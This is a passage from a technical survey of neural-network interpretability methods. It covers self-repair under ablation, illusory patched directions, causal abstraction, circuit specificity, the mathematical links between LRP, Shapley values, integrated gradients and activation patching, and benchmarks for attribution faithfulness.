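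They found two causes. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation, just as $h_2$ does. In the middle layers, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for the effect.

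Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study to single heads and ordinary text in several families of models. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

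Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalising factor falls from $S$ to $S'$, which amplifies everything that remains:

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's contribution falls by 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss. On the tokens where a head contributed most, this mechanism repaired roughly 30% of its direct contribution on average, although Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication. They had first assumed that models repaired themselves deliberately, and they now warn that much of the effect may be a side effect of ablation.

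Rushing and Nanda also argue that self-repair does limited damage to the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they stay at the top of the ranking even if repair hides much of their effect. This defence is reasonable for ordinary text, where repair is usually partial. It works less well for narrow tasks, where Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that repair can be complete or even excessive. In the indirect object task, for example, noising puts one of the three name movers near the bottom of the ranking.

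### A direction that only seems to carry information

Patching a single direction instead of a whole component creates a different problem. Add a fourth unit to the toy network's second layer:

$$h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3 + 2 h_4$$

The sum $A + B$ never exceeds 2, so $h_4$ is 0 for every input and the network still computes "or". The inputs (0,0) and (0,1) differ only in $h_3$, by 1. Swapping their activations along the direction that weights $h_3$ and $h_4$ equally spreads this difference over both units. Each unit rises by ½ in the run on (0,0), which changes the output from 0 to 1, and falls by ½ in the run on (0,1), which changes the output from 1 to 0.

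The network's output does not depend on $h_3$, and $h_4$ carries no information, yet the direction passes the test perfectly for this pair, as if the network read $x_2$ from it. The swap uses the information in $h_3$ to activate $h_4$, which is normally dormant.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) credits Makelov, Lange and Nanda with demonstrating this possibility for DAS in 2023. DAS is vulnerable because it chooses a direction for its effect on the output, and a dormant part can supply that effect. One safeguard is to patch the parts of the direction separately. In the example, swapping either part alone has no effect, because the output ignores $h_3$ and $h_4$ is 0 in both runs. An effect that appears only when the two are combined is suspect.

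### Activations that no input produces

The illusion depends on an activation that never occurs naturally, with $h_4$ at ½. Interaction can occur without such an activation. Noising and denoising $A$ put the first layer in the states (0,1) and (1,0), which real inputs also produce, and INT is still −1. Patching $h_1$ creates an unnatural state without interaction. Noising $h_1$ sets the second layer to $(0, 1, 1)$ and the output to −1, which the original network never produces.

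Grant and colleagues show that unnatural activations are hard to avoid. If a class's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc at a distance of $r\sqrt2$ from its centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution: adding the difference between two class averages, rebuilding an activation from SAE features, and a variant of DAS.

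An unnatural activation can produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Their example is a small network with inputs $p_1$ to $p_4$ and three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75p_1 + 0.25p_2 + 0.5p_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_1 + p_2 - p_3 - p_4)$$

The network chooses class A if $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is positive. Class A has the activations $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B has $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The difference between their averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to a class B activation should turn it into class A:

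| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example of A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second example of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either example of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First example of B, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second example of B, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted activations give the desired answer. But the first works only through $u_3$, which is inactive for every natural input, so its success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. Grant and colleagues also show that a hidden pathway may affect the output only in some contexts, so a test in one context can miss it.

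Some unnatural activations are harmless. For example, moving an activation along a direction that later layers don't use can't change their result. Whether a deviation matters also depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't affect the final answer may still alter intermediate steps. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far interventions move activations and repeating the interventions in different contexts.

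They also tried adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same meaning. On a Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the deviation without reducing accuracy. In tests on artificial data, directions learned with the penalty also transferred better to new classes. This supports using natural activations where possible, but a hidden pathway may still be active even when the deviation is smaller, and they have no general method for identifying harmful deviations. For ablations, Rushing and Nanda suggest either holding the normalisation factor fixed or not replacing activations with zeros, which disturbs the size of the residual stream most.

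### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, a relationship called causal abstraction. It looks for a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. Grant and colleagues cite an argument by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can align a network with any algorithm.

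The toy network shows how a flexible map can do this. Suppose someone claims that its first layer computes $E$, which is 1 if exactly one input is on, and that the network then outputs "$x_1$ or $E$". This algorithm gives the right answer for all four inputs, although the first layer only copies $x_1$ and $x_2$. A map can translate $(A, B)$ into $(A, E)$. Changing $E$ then means translating the activation, replacing $E$ and translating back, which sets $B$ to 1 if $A$ and $E$ differ and to 0 if they are equal. The network's output then matches the algorithm's prediction every time.

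The test succeeds because the map computes $E$ itself, much as a probe with hidden units can compute what the second layer computes. A linear map can't compute $E$. If swapping in values from (1,0) and from (0,1) each turns the output on in a run on (0,0), then swapping in values from (1,1) does too, but the algorithm requires an output of 0.

A perfect match is therefore weak evidence for a claim of causal abstraction unless the map is too simple to have matched many other algorithms equally well. Restricting the map to linear functions, as DAS does, makes the test harder to pass, but the test can then miss variables that the network uses in a nonlinear form.

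### How consistent and specific circuits are

Even if every intervention works as intended, a circuit may not describe one particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter for different examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms performance on its task more than removing another task's circuit does.

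The study covers six tasks, including addition, the indirect object task and science questions, in five models. For each example, it selects the top 10% of parts using two fast approximations of patching: EAP-IG, which uses averaged gradients, and RelP, which uses relevance propagation. A task's circuit consists of the parts selected in at least half of the examples. The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit, minus the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits.

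| Parts of the circuit | Method | Typical share of an example's parts in the task circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. SAE features, tested only in Gemma-2-2B, behaved much like neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Removing these blocks would probably hurt performance on almost any task, so a large effect from removing a component doesn't show that its role is specific to the task being studied.

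The study removed components by setting their outputs to zero, which might have exaggerated the general damage, but its conclusions held when it used average outputs instead. The choice of method for finding circuits mattered more, as the two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 (1 means identical), less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Some differences between published circuits may therefore reflect the method used to find them rather than the task.

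One reply is that shared components are themselves a discovery, since a model may well use the same ones to retrieve information for many tasks. But a researcher who wants to explain or change one behaviour needs to know which components are specific to it. To test this, the researcher can remove the proposed circuit and measure performance on unrelated tasks as well as the original one. Addition passed a version of this test when removing only the components of its circuit that were absent from another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but 25% on the other tasks.

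## How the four measures are related mathematically

Relevance propagation, Shapley values and activation patching all divide an output, or a change in it, among inputs or components. Under the right conditions, they give identical results on a linear model, so researchers can trace their disagreements on real networks to specific causes. Probes measure something else, and no formula converts a probe's accuracy into any of the other three measures.

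### Where the methods agree

Take a linear model and a baseline input $x'$:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Replacing input $i$ with its baseline value changes the output by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. The leave-one-out effect, every term in the Shapley average and both patching effects are therefore equal:

$$\text{LOO}_i = \phi_i = \text{NIE}_i = \text{PIE}_i = w_i (x_i - x'_i)$$

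For a linear model, LRP's 0-rule assigns $w_i x_i$ to input $i$, which matches the other methods' $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ only if the baseline $b_i$ is 0. For $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ at (4, 1), the 0-rule assigns 8 and 3. With (1, 1) as the baseline, the other methods assign 6 and 0, where the second value is 0 because $x_2$ equals its baseline. Applying the 0-rule to differences from the baseline, much as DeepLIFT does, removes the discrepancy.

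*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves the zero-baseline case for gradient times input, the ε-rule, DeepLIFT and leave-one-out. It also shows that, in this case, the scores of any group of inputs add up to the effect of removing that group. No pair of scores has this property for the toy network at (1,1).

Some LRP rules give different results from the other methods even on a linear model. If two inputs contribute 5 and −2 to an output of 3, the αβ-rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ assigns them 3 and 0.

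### Curvature and interaction

Nonlinearity can make the methods give different results. One reason is that the output may curve as a single input changes, so its slope at one point poorly predicts the effect of a large change. For $f = x^2$ at $x = 3$, setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 9, but gradient times input gives $3 \times 6 = 18$.

Curvature alone doesn't make Shapley values differ from patching effects. If the output is a sum of curved functions of one input each, removing an input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the same for components: INT is zero whenever the effects of moving a component and moving its bypass add up, even if each effect is curved. They use this to explain why most Tracr models show no interaction. Tracr stores each variable of the original program in its own set of directions, and each operation reads only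 the variables it needs.

The other cause is interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another. The function $f = x_1^2 x_2$ has both. At (2, 3), with 0 as the baseline, its output is 12:

| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one input to the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Shapley values | 6 | 6 | 12 |
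| Integrated gradients | 8 | 4 | 12 |

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) explain such differences by writing the network's output as a Taylor series. Gradient times input and the ε-rule keep only first-order terms. Shapley values and integrated gradients distribute all the terms, but Shapley values divide each shared term equally among its inputs, while integrated gradients divide it in proportion to the exponents, here 2 to 1. The 2021 paper suggests integrated gradients for cases where an input that contributes more should receive more credit, a preference about fairness that examining the network can't settle.

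### A Shapley value is halfway between two patching effects

The link between Shapley values and mediation takes only a few lines to derive. Treat one component $M$ as a player and everything else in the network, $E$, as the other. A player is present when it has its clean state and absent when it has its corrupted state. The four coalition values are then the four runs that define INT:

$$v(\emptyset) = Y(a'), \quad v(\{M\}) = Y(a', M(a)), \quad v(\{E\}) = Y(a, M(a')), \quad v(\{M, E\}) = Y(a)$$

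With two players, there are two orders. If $M$ arrives first, it adds the denoising effect, and if it arrives second, it adds the noising effect:

$$\phi_M = \tfrac12 \underbrace{\big[v(\{M\}) - v(\emptyset)\big]}_{\text{PIE}} + \tfrac12 \underbrace{\big[v(\{M,E\}) - v(\{E\})\big]}_{\text{NIE}} = \text{PIE} + \tfrac12\,\text{INT}$$

For $A$ in the toy network, the PIE is 1 and the NIE is 0, so its Shapley value is ½. The rest of the network gets the pure direct effect plus the other half of INT, and the two shares add up to the total effect.

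In the indirect object circuit, the name mover L9H9 has a PIE of 2.575 and an NIE of 0.294, so its two-player Shapley value, the average of the two, is 1.43. The S-inhibition head L8H6 has a PIE of −0.021 and an NIE of 1.214, which average to 0.60. The average therefore reflects L8H6's importance, although its denoising effect is near zero, and understates L9H9's importance less than noising does. But the average alone doesn't show that L8H6 has almost no effect by itself, or that other heads can largely replace L9H9.

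Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *The Weighted Möbius Score*, give a more general result, of which this identity is a special case. They write attribution methods as weighted sums of the interaction terms $c_T$, the amounts that each group $T$ adds beyond what its smaller subgroups add:

$$\text{PIE}_i = c_{\{i\}}, \qquad \text{NIE}_i = \sum_{T \ni i} c_T, \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

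They call the middle quantity the total indirect effect, and their mediators are input features rather than attention heads. In the formulas, the PIE leaves out every interaction, the NIE counts each one in full for every member, and the Shapley value divides each one equally among its members. With two players, the only interaction is INT, so the Shapley value gives each player half of it.

Researchers in other fields have met the same problem and averaged in the same way. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) covers a case where a variable and its coefficient both change. If the variable rises from 2 to 5 and its coefficient from 1 to 3, the rise in the variable adds 3 under the old coefficient and 9 under the new one. The Shapley value of that rise is the average, 6. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that sharing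 interactions equally gives Shapley values for any number of factors.

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data*, study how a diabetes drug prevents deaths, for instance by making a first cardiovascular event less likely. They calculate what would happen if only the risk of that event changed from its placebo level to its drug level. The answer depends on whether the other risks are held at their placebo or drug levels, just as a patching effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. The effects along separate paths may not add up to the drug's total effect, but they do if each is averaged over all the orders in which the risks can be changed.

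Restricting the order in which inputs are added gives Shapley values another link to mediation. Suppose an input $G$ influences another input $D$, with $D = \gamma G$ on average, and the model computes $\beta_1 G + \beta_2 D$. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) allows only the order in which the cause, $G$, comes first. Under the conditional value function, $G$ then gets $\beta_1 G + \beta_2 \gamma G$. This is its total effect, the sum of its direct effect and its indirect effect through $D$, so it measures something different from the ½ assigned to $A$.

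### More than two players

The two-player identity applies to one component at a time. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce an output of 1. For each head, the PIE is 1 and the NIE is 0, so each gets ½ in its own two-player game, and the scores add up to 1½. If all three heads are players in one game, each gets ⅓ and the scores add up to 1, the correct total. Averaging noising and denoising therefore doesn't give the Shapley values of a game with many heads. Computing exact values for GPT-2 small's 144 heads would require evaluating $2^{144}$ coalitions, but they can be estimated by sampling. Neuron Shapley, which *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) cites in its study of backup heads, uses neurons as the players.

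Grouping the heads makes the calculation possible. Take the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit as one player and the other 118 as the second. In the results of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, replacing the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, replacing the other heads lowers it by 1.44, and replacing both lowers it by 3.68. The Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{circuit}} = \tfrac12(4.75 + 2.24) \approx 3.50, \qquad \phi_{\text{others}} = \tfrac12(1.44 - 1.07) \approx 0.19$$

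The small value for the other heads averages their help when the circuit is intact with their harm when it isn't, so it doesn't mean that they hardly matter.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which average the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

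The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the toy network, the line from (0,0) to (1,1) passes through the points $(t, t)$. The slope of the output with respect to either input is 1 until $t$ reaches ½ and 0 after that, so each input gets an attribution of ½.

These agree with the Shapley values here, and there is a general reason for the resemblance. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many, infinitely small players. To see the connection, split each input's change from the baseline into $n$ equal pieces and make every piece a player. In a random order, when a fraction $t$ of all pieces has arrived, about the same fraction of each input's pieces has arrived. The current input is therefore close to $x' + t(x - x')$. The next piece of input $i$ adds about

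$$\frac{x_i - x'_i}{n} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

to the output. Adding up the $n$ pieces gives the integral above as $n$ grows, so integrated gradients are the Aumann–Shapley value of the inputs.

Ordinary Shapley values turn each input fully on or off, while integrated gradients increase all the inputs together gradually. Integrated gradients require far fewer runs, but they evaluate the network at intermediate points such as (0.3, 0.3), which the toy network never receives. In a language model, the intermediate vectors usually aren't the embeddings of any token.

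Completeness resembles conservation in LRP, and *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) uses it as a conservation rule. The paper applies integrated gradients separately to the attention and MLP parts of each layer in BERT, multiplies the resulting shares along each path, and adds up the paths. The combined shares still sum to 1, but they only approximate the shares computed for the whole layer. The closeness of the approximation depends mainly on the attention baseline.

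### Attribution patching

With 1,000 pairs of prompts and 144 heads, exact patching takes 144,000 patched runs. Attribution patching, a method proposed by Neel Nanda, estimates all the effects from gradients:

$$\text{NIE} \approx \big(M(a) - M(a')\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}\right|_{\text{clean run}}$$

Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation in the clean run. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs, however many components there are. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses it for all its circuits because exact patching takes much more computation.

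The estimate is exact if the output is linear between the two activations, but it can be far off otherwise. Suppose a component's activation $m$ is 5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the output is $\min(m, 1)$. Patching changes the output by 1. The slope at 5 is 0, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0. The slope at 0 is 1, so using the corrupted run's slope to estimate the PIE gives 5. These two estimates differ because of curvature. The example has no interaction, so it would be a mistake to treat their difference as INT.

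Averaging the slope over the path from 0 to 5 gives 0.2, and $5 \times 0.2$ is the correct effect. EAP-IG, one of the two methods used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, is based on this idea, but it moves the whole input from corrupted to clean, so the rest of the network changes too. For $A$ in the toy network, EAP-IG gives ½, which is the Shapley value, while the NIE is 0 and the PIE is 1. Averaging over more steps wouldn't bring the estimate closer to either patching effect.

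These approximations are sometimes unusable. In preliminary tests for *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, edge attribution patching didn't find circuits with reasonable faithfulness. The researchers used exact patching instead and limited the search to attention heads.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from LRP:

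$$\text{NIE} \approx \big(M(a) - M(a')\big)^\top \rho, \qquad R_j = M_j(a)\, \rho_j$$

The coefficient $\rho$ is the relevance per unit of activation. LRP normally multiplies it by the activation itself. RelP instead multiplies it by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, which gives LRP the same baseline as patching. In a ReLU network with the 0-rule everywhere, $\rho$ is the gradient, so RelP and attribution patching are identical.

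Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts in eight models. The table shows the correlation of each method's estimates with exact patching, for attribution patching first and RelP second:

| Patched activation | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753 / 0.968 | 0.740 / 0.853 | 0.391 / 0.769 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
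| Attention outputs | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.395 / 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.471 / 0.622 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models, all except attention in GPT-2 Small. The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, are much weaker than the rest, so RelP isn't yet a dependable substitute for patching in large models.

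In the GPT-2 models, the improvement came from only two changes to the gradient, with no special rule for attention. The first treats the normalisation factor as a constant. The second replaces the slope of GELU at the current point with the ratio of its output to its input, where GELU is the smooth variant of ReLU used in these models.

A small example suggests why freezing the normalisation factor helps. Moving a vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves its length at 1, but a linear estimate using the length's gradient at the starting point gives 0. Swapping one name's activation for another's may well also change the direction while keeping the length similar. In that case, holding the normalisation factor constant is more accurate than using its gradient.

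The prompts also favoured the approximation. Each corrupted prompt swapped the two names and changed nothing else. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 small, such swaps produced much less interaction than prompts with three unrelated names. RelP may therefore do worse with other corruptions, though this inference combines two separate studies and needs a direct test.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP and integrated gradients with ten steps to find circuits of SAE features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, and the two methods were about equally faithful. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between RelP and EAP-IG scores for the same example, so these two methods can't both accurately rank all components by their patching effects.

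Part of the disagreement between RelP and EAP-IG may concern components that hardly matter. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) compared another single-pass method with exact patching on all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rank correlation was 0.905 over the heads with a real effect but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. This can't fully explain the disagreement between RelP and EAP-IG, because the circuits built from their highest-scoring components also overlapped very little. When using a fast method, it therefore makes sense to patch at least its top-ranked components exactly.

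### Why probes stand apart

Fitting a probe requires activations and labels, but not the network's output. If we change the toy network's output to $h_1 - h_2 + 5h_3$, a probe for $x_2$ at $h_3$ is unchanged and still perfect, but the patching effect of $h_3$ between (1,1) and (0,0) rises from 0 to 5. The probe's accuracy therefore can't determine the patching effect, since the accuracy is the same for any output weight on $h_3$.

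To connect the two, we need the output's gradient as well as the property's activation pattern. In the toy network's second layer, the pattern for $x_2$ is $(1, \tfrac12, 1)$ and the output weights are $(1, -1, 0)$. Their product is

$$1 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times (-1) + 1 \times 0 = \tfrac12$$

This equals the average effect of turning on $x_2$, which raises the output by 1 when $x_1$ is off and by 0 when it is on. The pattern describes how the activations differ with $x_2$, and the weights determine what those differences do to the output. In a deep network, the gradient would give only a local estimate, and a pattern may include other properties that occur together with the probed one.

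### The answers side by side

The next table compares the methods at (1,1), with (0,0) as the baseline or corrupted input. For Shapley values and integrated gradients, the players are $A$ and $B$ in the first two columns and the three second-layer units in the other columns. The probe predicts $x_2$ from one unit at a time, using the best threshold over all four inputs.

| Measure | $A$ | $B$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
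|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, 0-rule, bias in the denominator | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| LRP, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Noising effect (NIE) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Denoising effect (PIE) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Probe accuracy for $x_2$ | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The output is linear in the second-layer units, so every attribution method except the αβ-rule agrees on them. These methods disagree about $A$ and $B$ because $A$ and $B$ interact.

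Which method is possible often depends on computing time and access to the model. Jantsch and colleagues report that exact patching took about three times as long as their single-pass method on short factual prompts (14.9 seconds versus 5.0 seconds), but over 40 times as long on questions with a supporting passage (about 90 minutes versus two minutes).

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Claim it can support |
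|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | One forward and one backward pass per output | Weights and activations | The chosen rules divide this score in this way |
| Integrated gradients | A forward and a backward pass per step, often ten or more steps | Gradients | The change from the baseline divides in this way along a straight path |
| Shapley values | $2^n$ runs for $n$ inputs, or hundreds with sampling | Outputs only | Adding this input changes the output by this much on average, given a definition of absence |
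| Probes | One run per labelled example, then very little | Activations | This kind of probe can read the property here |
| Activation patching | Two runs per pair of prompts, plus one per component | Reading and replacing activations | Replacing this activation changes the output by this much for these prompts |
| Attribution patching, RelP | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair | Activations and gradients | This component is a good candidate for exact patching |

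## Testing explanations against known answers

For the toy network, we can explain why one method gives $A$ a score of 0 and others give it ½ or 1. With a large model, a user usually sees only that the lists differ. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem. Explanation methods often rank the same features differently, and practitioners have no principled way to choose between them.

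Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods answer different questions. But EAP-IG and RelP select different components even though both approximate activation patching. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the EAP-IG circuits of the two Gemma-2 models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks (93.5% and 98.5%), and EAP-IG generally selected more components from early layers than RelP did. When two estimates of the same quantity conflict, at least one is wrong, and finding out which requires a test.

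### Removing inputs in order of importance

The most common test removes inputs from most to least important and plots the model's output after each step as a deletion curve. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts with no inputs and adds them in the same order, so a larger area is better.

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive if it contains "superb" or "wonderful", and 0.1 otherwise. For a review with these two words and "film", three rankings produce these curves:

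| Ranking | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, wonderful, film | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| superb, film, wonderful | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| film, superb, wonderful | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 |

Only the top ranking does well on both. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the same kind of drop at chosen points. For the two highest-ranked words, comprehensiveness is the drop in probability from removing them, which is 0.8 under the top ranking and 0 under the other two.

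Delaunay computed all four scores for a small decision model, averaging comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words:

| Task | Score | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.195 |
| Sentence pairs | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.277 | 0.289 | 0.260 | 0.528 |
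| Sentence pairs | Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.320 | 0.238 | 0.197 | 0.510 |
| Sentence pairs | Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.493 |
| Medical notes | Comprehensiveness | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.056 |
| Medical notes | Sufficiency | 0.059 | −0.022 | −0.065 | 0.393 |
| Medical notes | Deletion area | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.122 | 0.561 |
| Medical notes | Insertion area | 0.808 | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.502 |

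KernelSHAP has the best score in five of the eight rows. Leave-one-out is the worst of the three methods on comprehensiveness and deletion, but the best on insertion for sentence pairs. The negative sufficiency values mean the model was more confident when given only the highest-ranked words than when given the whole note.

All three methods computed their scores by deleting words, and the test also deleted words. This gives them an advantage over a method such as LRP, which never removes anything. In the extreme case, one could try every possible order of deleting the words and choose the one with the smallest deletion area. That ranking would be guaranteed to win, but the result would not show how it performs under any other kind of change to the text.

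The output may also fall because a text with missing words is strange, rather than because it has lost information. Hooker and colleagues proposed a retraining test in 2019 to separate these causes. The test removes the highest-ranked inputs from every training example, trains a new network on the rest, and measures how much accuracy falls.

Retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. If two inputs always carry the same information and the original network uses only one of them, the retrained network can learn to use the other once the first is removed. Accuracy then stays the same, so a correct explanation fails the test. Retraining a large language model for every method and every fraction of removed inputs would also be impractical.

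### An answer key from grammar

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. Arras and colleagues used this rule to test explanations. They collected 29,000 examples from natural text and used a parser to find each verb's subject. They then explained the logit of the verb form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form. They scored explanations only for correct predictions, and an explanation scored well if it highlighted the subject.

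Besides gradients and the two LRP variants, they tested ALTI-Logit. This method splits the final vector into the contributions of attention and MLP blocks, then traces the attention contributions back to input tokens but leaves the MLP contributions undivided. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject, in percent:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
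|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP is far ahead on the Llama models but comes third on GPT-2, behind ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP. Gradient size ties for first on BERT base but is barely better than chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain these reversals, since the architectures have mostly similar parts. A method's success on one family of models is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

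The results also depend on the choice of measure. One measure used by Arras and colleagues counted a token as correct if it belonged to the subject and had a positive score, or lay outside the subject and had a score of zero or less. Random scores were right about 50% of the time, and the LRP variants only 23% to 45%. Arras and colleagues concluded that the measure was inadequate. This is reasonable, because words outside the subject can indicate its number, as "these" does in "these keys". But the same fact weakens their other measures, because if a model relies on "these", a faithful explanation that highlights it will be rated lower.

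Answer keys can also contain mistakes. A 2023 version of this test marked the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. Methods are scored by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for each sentence where a subject token ranks first, ½ where the best one ranks second, and so on. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with the faulty key and 0.81 with the corrected one. CP-LRP scored 0.71 with the corrected key, so the mistake changed ALTI-Logit's score by more than the difference between the two methods.

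### Planted evidence

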